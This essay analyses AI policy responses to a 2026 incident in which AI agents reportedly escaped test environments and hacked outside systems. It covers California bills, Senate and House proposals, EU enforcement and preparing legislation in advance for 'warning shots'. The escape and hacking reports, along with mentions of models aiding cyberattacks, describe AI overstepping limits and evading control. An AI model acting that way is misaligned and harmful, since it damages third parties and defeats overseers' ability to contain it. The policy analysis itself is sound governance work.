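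OpenAI had already been preparing much of the rest. Lehane referred readers to a blueprint for a federal framework. OpenAI (2026) had also published a policy agenda on 3 June with a section on the safety of frontier models. The company had been working on state laws too. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes a campaign to get similar laws passed in enough states to create something like a national standard. In July, Lehane (2026) had defended this strategy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, citing California, New York and Illinois.

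"U-turn" is therefore about right for some of OpenAI's positions, but it overstates the change in its ideas. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills, and Lehane acknowledged that it had not supported some of them before. The events of that summer seem to have affected which policies OpenAI would accept more than which policies people proposed.

OpenAI had a stake in the rules it supported. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) remarked that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She also noted that OpenAI's list was close to European rules that Brussels had just agreed to scale back.

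### California signs two older bills

Newsom signed two of the four bills that same week. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Both bills dated from early 2025, well over a year before the break-in. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* records that the bill's legislative sponsor introduced it on 21 February 2025 and that the state Senate passed it 31 to 7 in January 2026, six months before the break-in. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists AI safety groups among the supporters of SB 813 and technology trade associations among its opponents. The official sponsor of SB 813 was Fathom, a nonprofit that had promoted independent verification.

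The idea behind SB 813 also predated the bill's latest publicity. According to a California State Senate release, the law carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, and SB 53 left them out. SB 813 brings back outside assessment on a voluntary basis, starting on 1 January 2027.

It's hard to tell how much difference the break-in made. It may have encouraged Newsom to sign and helped persuade OpenAI. But the Senate majority in January was already large, so both bills could well have become law without the break-in. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

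### Nineteen days in the Senate

Senators already had plenty of proposals. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control. After the break-in, they wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote. Solender quotes their claim that swarms of rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger. The bill already offered a remedy for the problem they were describing, so they did not need to change it. Zahariadis called this doctrinal coupling.

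John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a broader proposal with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz. They had not released the text, but it built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. John Kennedy, a Republican, had a newer, narrower bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch". Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

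The mood changed within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November midterms as essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

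Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives the fullest account of why. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted companies to regulate themselves. Several senators said their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in depth, even though the news was covering it heavily. There was also little time to pass a bill, because the House was about to leave for six weeks and would not return until after the election.

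Lawmakers also disagreed over substance. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, already had a bill that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and block state laws on AI development for three years. The block on state laws put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers agreed on very little. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a relatively toothless measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election.

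Solender points out that the parties now cooperate most often during crises, and mentions the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The president supported all three. An AI law in September 2026 would have needed sixty votes in the Senate, floor time in a House whose Speaker did not want it, and the signature of a president who denied there was a problem.

This also partly tests Leicht's advice to wait. The danger was much easier to see in 2026 than in 2023, and Congress still did not act. Leicht could answer that the first campaign had strengthened the opposition, but Trump and Johnson talked mainly about growth and competition with China, and they probably would have done so without that campaign.

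### European powers that arrived on schedule

The European Union could respond without passing a new law. Its rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, weeks after the break-in, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawals, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Legislators had chosen that date two years earlier, so it was luck that the Commission gained these powers so soon after the break-in.

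The Commission also had staff to use these powers. Uuk counts more than 125 employees at its AI Office and a panel of 60 independent experts. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month, because both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

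However, the Act may not cover the event. Gstrein and his co-authors explain that it excludes systems intended purely for research and development, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal tests beyond the Commission's reach. The drafters were thinking mainly about products on the market. If the lawyers are right, the Act was ready in time but does not cover the case that made people want it, much as the Commission's original proposal did not provide for ChatGPT.

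### Proposals or political support?

The main measures people discussed after the break-in were mostly older than the break-in itself.

| Measure | Origin | Older than the break-in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing framework | Executive order of June 2026 | Yes | Already in place |
| OpenAI's request for national rules | Its blueprint and June policy agenda, with additions | At least in part | No federal law before the midterms |
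| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from early 2025 | Yes | Signed in September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Yes | No law before the midterms |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Built on a bill from the previous Congress | In part | Talks stalled in September |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | September 2026 | No | No law before the midterms |
| EU enforcement powers | AI Act of 2024 | Yes | In force from 2 August |

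California and Congress both had proposals that matched the problem and had bipartisan or wide support. California also had a legislature that had already voted for one of them and a governor who had asked for the advice it was based on. The people who controlled Congress's calendar and the veto over its bills were opposed. The European Union had settled its political argument in 2023, so in 2026 it needed only officials willing to use the law.

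Missing political support looks like a much larger obstacle than the lack of an agreed proposal. Congress had half a dozen proposals and, as with Clinton's health reform, had not settled on any. If it had agreed by June on a text about whether to override state laws, the Senate might have been able to vote in September, but the text would not have changed Johnson's mind or Trump's.

None of this proves that the prepared texts made a difference where they passed. California and the European Union both had one, so neither shows what would have happened without it. The closest comparison is Washington in 2023, when leaders of both parties wanted to do something about AI but had little prepared. They produced a roadmap but no bill, perhaps partly because Congress was divided then too. The White House issued an executive order, which the next president revoked on his first day.

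## AI policy windows opened by elections

Donald Trump could revoke Biden's AI order because he had won an election. Unlike accidents, elections have known dates and change who is in office to respond. After an accident, the same officials usually remain and must answer for a new problem, whereas an election replaces some of them with winners who have promises to keep and people to appoint. Zahariadis therefore expected doctrinal coupling in political windows, meaning that policymakers choose a policy before they find a problem for it.

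Which offices change hands also matters. A new president can use existing powers to do a good deal alone within hours. A midterm election can give Congress to the other party, but the president stays and can veto what it passes. The United States has held one election of each kind since ChatGPT appeared.

### A new president in January 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office, in a document that revoked 78 presidential actions. Repeal is the easiest proposal to prepare because nobody has to design a new policy. Defenders of a policy that rests on an executive order should assume that its opponents will have a repeal ready for the next election.

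In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the order's main safety rule, which would have made companies report on their safety tests every quarter, but it had not issued the final version by inauguration day. On 23 January 2025, Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with his own policy.

The US AI Safety Institute was vulnerable too, since the Commerce Department had created it and no law required it to exist. Its supporters had foreseen this risk, and in April 2024 Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two other senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. A Senate committee approved the bill in July. The election gave supporters a clear deadline, but they could not get Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

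The institute survived anyway under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, made it industry's main contact in government, and it kept testing models for dangers such as help with cyber attacks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes CAISI as an entity that Lutnick created. Being seen this way probably helps protect CAISI, because a Republican administration has less reason to abolish an agency it regards as its own. Ellwood's new name for prepaid medical care had similarly helped Nixon's officials regard the idea as their own.

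### What the new administration took up

Heritage's *Mandate for Leadership* said little about AI. A draft executive order by Trump's allies, which the *Washington Post* reported in July 2024, was closer to what he later did. It called for an immediate review of burdensome regulations and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate models. Trump's January 2025 order did begin a review, but almost any president who had campaigned against regulation would have done that. The same order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. Their request for ideas from the public, which drew more than 10,000 comments, suggests that the administration had a direction but had not settled the details.

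One prepared proposal made it through the House. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had argued in 2024 for a "learning period" in which governments would hold back from new AI rules, and the huge budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike out anything in such a bill that isn't really about the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get round this by requiring states to accept the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme.

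On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The president's party controlled both chambers and supporters had been making the case for a year, but many Republican governors and some Republican senators did not want Washington to cancel their states' laws. That December, Trump gave supporters part of what they wanted. He signed an order telling officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some of the same broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome.

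The administration changed course in 2026 without an election. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. Its position shifted after Anthropic announced a new AI model, Mythos, in April. The 2024 election had determined who would make the decisions, but some of those people changed their minds only because of the new model.

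### What companies and campaigners had ready for the midterms

Two days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reported that OpenAI had been stockpiling policy proposals since August, "some new and some repackaged". The company planned to release them right after the vote, starting in the lame-duck session, the weeks in which the old Congress still meets. The proposals covered four subjects:

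- "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards that would let people keep control of the most powerful systems
- agreements with communities near data centres, along with state bills to give residents a say, and a new name for the buildings, "AI compute campuses"
- training for workers, help for people whose jobs change, and easier ways to start a business
- American leadership in setting global standards.

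OpenAI's Lehane wanted to reach the people who would run for president in 2028 as well as the new Congress. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a memo in which Lehane warned candidates against supporting a moratorium on data centres. He cited his own polling, in which 66 percent of voters wanted AI development to continue, most of them with stronger safeguards, and 24 percent wanted a pause. A company's own poll is weak evidence of what voters think, but the memo makes it clearer that OpenAI was preparing partly to head off proposals it disliked.

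Most of the stockpiled proposals were at an early stage. The phrase "speed limits," for example, is memorable but leaves open what the government would measure and who would enforce the limit. Critics had already found similar gaps in OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized the blueprint for stating developers' liability as a single principle without a workable standard. It also questioned the need for a new market of private assessors when only about five companies needed assessing.

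Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's report of 16 October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it had been advocating these proposals since June.

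VandeHei and Allen mention that Meta was strengthening its ties with Democrats, who would have more power if they won.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) reviewed many other proposals the day before the vote. They included a ban on superintelligence, mandatory insurance, and a rule that developers could use a model for internal research only after it had been in public use for three to nine months. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, but he supported better security for training and real access for independent evaluators. He expected many of the proposals to struggle in Congress and thought some could become tests for Democratic presidential candidates.

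Democrats were also drafting proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports two released on the same day. A House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks. Frontier's *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability* (2026) reports that Democrats then won both chambers of Congress.

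### Three bills in early December

A month after the vote there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of the Great American AI Act, the broad discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. Three members of each party introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post, rightly calls seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. By December Trahan had a revised version, which Obernolte had not signed on to.

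Of the other two, the SAFE AI Act came from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. Each would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force. The main differences are in how a model gets to market:

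| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model needs before release | No binding federal safety standard | It must meet standards the government sets | Government approval |

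Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which matters because the July break-in happened during an internal test. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek damages from the developer whose agents had broken in.

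The SAFE draft would also let CAISI control the speed of development by requiring companies to limit the resources they put into developing models or the growth in those models' capabilities. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

They stress SAFE's timing as a weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws at once, while the outside assessors meant to replace them would have taken years to set up.

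In July, groups also interpreted the FRONTIER bill's power over dangerous models differently. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, said the power could be used to suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. Both could be right if the government could intervene only after the developer had decided.

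### Where the provisions came from

Much of the July FRONTIER bill came from California. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Biden's order and California's SB 53. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 has almost exactly the same wording, and Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures. The shared figures are very good evidence of borrowing.

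Borrowed compute thresholds can go out of date. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability, so a threshold from 2023 could miss some dangerous models.

Independent verification also reached Congress from outside, through promoters including Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would have licensed verification organisations to audit developers, with penalties of $1 million per violation. In July, according to Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive praised FRONTIER and called for a competitive market of verifiers. Fathom fits Mukherjee and Howlett's term "instrument constituency" well, since it promoted one tool in Sacramento and then in Washington.

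Lorica worries most about who pays private verifiers. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top ratings. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would not remove the incentive to please a developer who can hire a different evaluator next year. The SAFE draft avoids the problem by using government staff, but the government would have to find enough people who understand the systems.

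SAFE's evaluators have a precedent in banking and nuclear power, where federal inspectors already work on site. In September, Adam Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Jacobs and Beyer had already introduced a bill on the transparency of AI models in March with a Republican, Mike Lawler (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026).

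Several earlier proposals included the power to stop a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. The September Senate draft would also have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The idea of requiring approval, as MONITOR does, is older still. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly argued for licensing powerful models, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, did before a Senate committee in May 2023.

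SAFE's limits on the pace of development are its newest part. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response, but that bill would only have CAISI track automated AI development, while SAFE would let CAISI set limits. OpenAI's "speed limits" are similar to SAFE's, though both ideas could easily have come from the July statement.

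Lorica had already raised the hardest question about such limits, which is whether it counts as self-improvement when a company uses a coding agent to improve its training process, or lets an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Almost every developer does something like this. The SAFE draft leaves CAISI to decide where the limits should be, much as Congress left CISA to decide who has to report a cyber attack.

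Most of the material was therefore older than the election. The clearest change was that none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act contained Obernolte and Trahan's three-year block on state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Bullock had called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the block made it worse than nothing as written. The July version of FRONTIER, the September Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would also have overridden at least some state laws.

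The election probably helped bring about this change, since Democrats no longer had to trade state powers for a Republican's agreement to bring a bill to a vote. But Democrats had objected to the provision since June. Maloy also wanted Utah and other states to have room for their own safeguards, so not every Republican made the provision a condition of support.

### From bill to law

The three bills have very little time left in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. They can reuse the text, which limits the setback, but they will have to start again in committee.

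The committee route was already slow. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats will run the committees from January, but they have not agreed on a bill either. Lieu opposed the June draft because it left out too many issues. 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* quotes his promise that a commission of House Democrats would propose its own framework by the end of the year. Cantwell's framework is another alternative.

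A broad bill can also go to several committees at once. Science and commerce committees usually deal with CAISI, while judiciary committees handle liability. When he released the SAFE outline, Beyer said the sponsors were working with the relevant committees and still wanted suggestions (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That is sensible, since committee members who help write a bill have less reason to block it.

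The lack of Republican support is the larger problem. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills, whereas FRONTIER had three Republican backers in July. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach sixty in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of those voting in each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

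Trump would probably, but not certainly, veto a strict bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and in September Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Yet his administration has been adding requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also think MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump might sign a law confirming powers he already uses, or he might see no need for one and prefer to keep his discretion.

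The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a different conclusion from the threat of a veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the new Congress wants heavy-handed rules but will need the agreement of an administration that prefers light ones, which gives legislators a chance to pass modest legislation that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

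California's experience with SB 1047 and the lighter SB 53 supports starting small, and a modest law in 2027 would do more than a strict bill that Trump vetoed. Strict rules also have drawbacks. NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the audits and data sharing in the June draft could expose developers' trade secrets. If legislators start with an ambitious regulator and get the details wrong, companies may spend years complying with tests that measure little.

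Cato would favour light regulation whoever was president, so the veto is a convenient argument for it. The more serious objection is that a weak law can close a policy window, as a hasty measure can after a disaster. This would be worse if the law also overrode stronger state laws, as the administration has wanted. A modest federal law that let states go further would carry much less of that risk, and Maloy's position suggests that some Republicans could accept one.

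Supporters of SAFE also have to think about the next presidential election. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. If Congress passed SAFE after July 2027 without changing the draft, most of its measures would first take effect under the next president, who could appoint a commerce secretary with no interest in using them.

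## Preparing AI safety proposals in advance: the case, the objections and the likely gain

The sponsors of the SAFE Act have a detailed draft but too few votes to pass it. Many people who work on AI safety want more proposals drafted in similar detail, because a future event could persuade legislators to pass them. They often call such an event a warning shot, meaning an alarming AI event that falls short of catastrophe.

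Calls to prepare for a warning shot began before the break-ins of 2026. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* appeared in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk. Its author had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), because they might invest in it and speed it up. The reaction to ChatGPT changed the author's mind, and the post called for preparing governments to respond "quickly and decisively". In 2024, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* guessed that there would be between zero and ten warning shots and asked for more research on them.

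### The case for preparing

Political interest in AI safety rises and falls, so advocates can use the quiet periods to write blueprints for rules that have no chance of passing yet. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made this argument in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She was writing after the 2025 Paris summit, where US vice president JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety. She also recommends persuading people that the risks matter and finding policies that serve goals governments already have. For instance, a government that doubts the extreme risks might still want a plan for dealing with AI-assisted attacks on its power grid.

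gabsherm thinks AI makes preparation more urgent than it is in other fields. Advocates of most causes can lose a vote, regroup and try again after the next election, because the underlying risk stays about the same. AI systems may go from fairly limited to capable of large-scale harm within a few years, which would leave only a handful of windows.

Some forum writers want AI safety organisations to make detailed plans for crises. One suggestion is that each organisation should pick the one to three crises it considers most likely, list the tasks it would carry out in each, and update the list twice a year. An organisation will probably pick the wrong crises, but its staff can adapt an existing plan faster than they can write a new one. Another suggestion is to decide in advance what to do in the first 72 hours, first week and first month of a crisis, including who writes the public explanation,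 who briefs officials and which policy they ask for.

The 72-hour deadline assumes that the first plausible interpretation of an event tends to stick. That may be true of headlines, but Congress was most active about two months after the July break-in, so a group that missed the first weekend still had time. Advocates also have to decide when to use their plan. If they treat every incident as an emergency, officials may stop listening, but if they wait for a disaster, they may act too late.

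Some safety specialists had no plan ready when the break-in happened. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* admits to having no great way to reduce the risks from models that companies use internally. It then lists some minimum requirements: outside auditors to oversee all internal use, logs of what untested models do, and a report whenever something this serious happens. These ideas are sensible, and the SAFE draft later covered internal use, but a list written after the event has no legal text or sponsor.

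### Treaties, red lines and crisis powers

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to international agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. They start from the view that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding coordination on frontier AI close to impossible for now. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation. They call their approach "second-best" because they would prefer governments to reach an agreement without a crisis.

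One proposal is for governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaties before a crisis. Diplomats would first settle each treaty's core, which would set out its scope, main obligations and technical terms and outline how countries would enforce it. The rest would be separate modules, so that negotiators could choose those that fit the crisis and amend them later. Countries would use existing enforcement bodies where possible. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each country gives up, until they decided to bring the treaty into force.

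The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate. Wilkinson and colleagues say that an American-led draft was ready years before there was enough political support to adopt it. The case supports only part of their argument, because no sudden crisis opened the policy window. Governments changed their positions gradually, helped by an understanding between the United States and China in 2013. Negotiators also changed the draft a good deal, and were still settling different deadlines for different groups of countries at the final meeting.

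"Red lines" would state in advance which AI risks are unacceptable. If someone crossed one, for instance by using AI to design a biological weapon, an agreed protocol would take effect, such as a duty to report the threat. Existing institutions can adopt such protocols within their own mandates, so this would not require a comprehensive treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, already has arrangements for crises and could extend them to a market crash caused by AI.

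Chatham House also wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crises. Most of them now only advise and do research, but they already test models under agreements with the companies and work with one another, so they have access that other public bodies lack. Teams from allied countries' institutes could help to diagnose an incident and keep it from spreading. Under its proposal, governments would also have emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system, that took effect under defined conditions. Courts could limit how governments used these powers.

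The emergency powers look like the most useful part of this plan, because officials can use existing powers within days, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. The treaties are much less likely to happen. The paper itself says that binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are "decades away at best". It also finds that a crisis is more likely to produce a lasting agreement if it harms all the major powers about equally. The July break-in did not meet that condition, since it involved two American companies.

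Some governments have started on the domestic part without waiting for an AI crisis. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 covers AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. That September, a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to handling security emergencies in generative AI services.

### What a prepared package contains

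A package for a legislature can be much smaller than a treaty. Suppose an advocacy group wants companies to prove that their test environments can contain AI agents with strong hacking skills. It would need a version short enough for a busy legislator to read between meetings, such as this invented one:

*A company that tests how well an AI agent can hack must first show an outside inspector that the agent cannot reach the internet. If an agent gets out anyway, the company must tell the government and everyone affected within 72 hours.*

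To turn those two sentences into legal text, the group has to define which agents count, who may inspect, what the penalties are and when the duties begin. It also has to name an agency. NIST, which houses CAISI, sets standards and does not normally regulate, so the group would have to propose a new office or a change to what the existing one does. Professional drafters in Congress will tidy up the bill's form, so the group can spend most of its effort on decisions like these. A bill of this kind could be only a few pages long.

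The group then needs a legislator to sponsor the bill, ideally one from each party on the relevant committee. gabsherm also advises building relationships with legislators' staff, because they shape the drafting and legislators tend to trust them more than outside experts. American charities that receive tax-deductible donations can do only limited lobbying, so the group may need a partner organisation to take the bill to Congress.

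The group should also write answers to the objections it expects. Companies will ask what an inspection costs and how inspectors would protect their trade secrets. Others will ask whether China would gain an advantage, whether an existing law already covers the problem, and whether the rule would have prevented the event in the news. Most of these questions follow from Kingdon's survival criteria, and a one-page answer to each is probably enough.

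Finally, the group needs variants, because it can't know what will open the window:

| What happens | Part of the proposal to lead with | Who could act first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from another company's test | Inspections of test environments | Congress or the Commerce Department |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts off a city's water | Logs and reports that help investigators trace the attack | The federal cybersecurity agency |
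| An employee reveals that a company hid an escape | Penalties for failing to report, and protection for whistleblowers | A state legislature |
| A new president wins an election | The overall design, with a list of steps that need no new law | The transition team |

Some events will not fit a proposal prepared in advance. If criminals attacked a water system with a model that anyone could download, inspecting companies' test environments would have made no difference, and a group that suggested otherwise would lose credibility.

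Dividing a proposal into separate parts also carries a risk, because legislators may adopt only the easiest part, declare the problem solved and close the window. The group should decide beforehand which parts are worth having on their own. In this example, a reporting duty would be useful even without inspections, but inspections might achieve very little without penalties.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend practising for crises with scenario exercises. A group could do this cheaply by asking former officials to play a committee chair, a company lobbyist and a White House adviser, and then to say which of the group's answers they found unconvincing.

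### Will a usable warning shot come?

Packages like this will achieve less if alarming events never come or officials ignore them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post from the summer of 2026, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The event has to be likely and has to come early enough for governments to respond. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more. The last condition is that a well-formed policy is available and has well-placed advocates. The post applies the other seven to several possible events:

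| Event | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | It would be sudden and impossible to ignore | Investigators might never establish AI's part, and people might want more AI for medicine |
| Armed robots policing a crowd | The footage would be disturbing | People get used to each step, and might blame the police or the manufacturer |
| AI-written software that lets drones defeat much larger forces | It could alarm national security officials | Governments might invest more in AI |
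| An AI-assisted attack on vital infrastructure | It would disrupt daily life | Many people already expect such attacks, and companies would offer AI as the defence |

The attention a cyberattack gets seems to depend less on its technical sophistication than on how visibly it disrupts people's lives. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never touched the pipeline's control systems, but it led to fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved.

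The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. That sets a high bar for "appropriate", because the post favours an immediate halt to making general AI more capable. An event that fell far short of prompting a halt could still open a policy window for inspections or incident reports.

Evidence may also change fewer minds than advocates expect. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The question that mattered most to their disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even that finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of doom only from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

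Several events that might have served as warning shots led to little action. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) first lists Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state hackers had used the company's coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks. The story made front pages, but the biggest response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Those break-ins got far less attention than the one at Hugging Face.

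By contrast, within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in its chief executive for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. The post suggests that much of the difference in response came from how the incidents were presented. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves stressed that the July incidents mattered, while lesser-known security firms published the details of the Mexican attacks. This is a guess, and the post mentions another explanation, that OpenAI's model had exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

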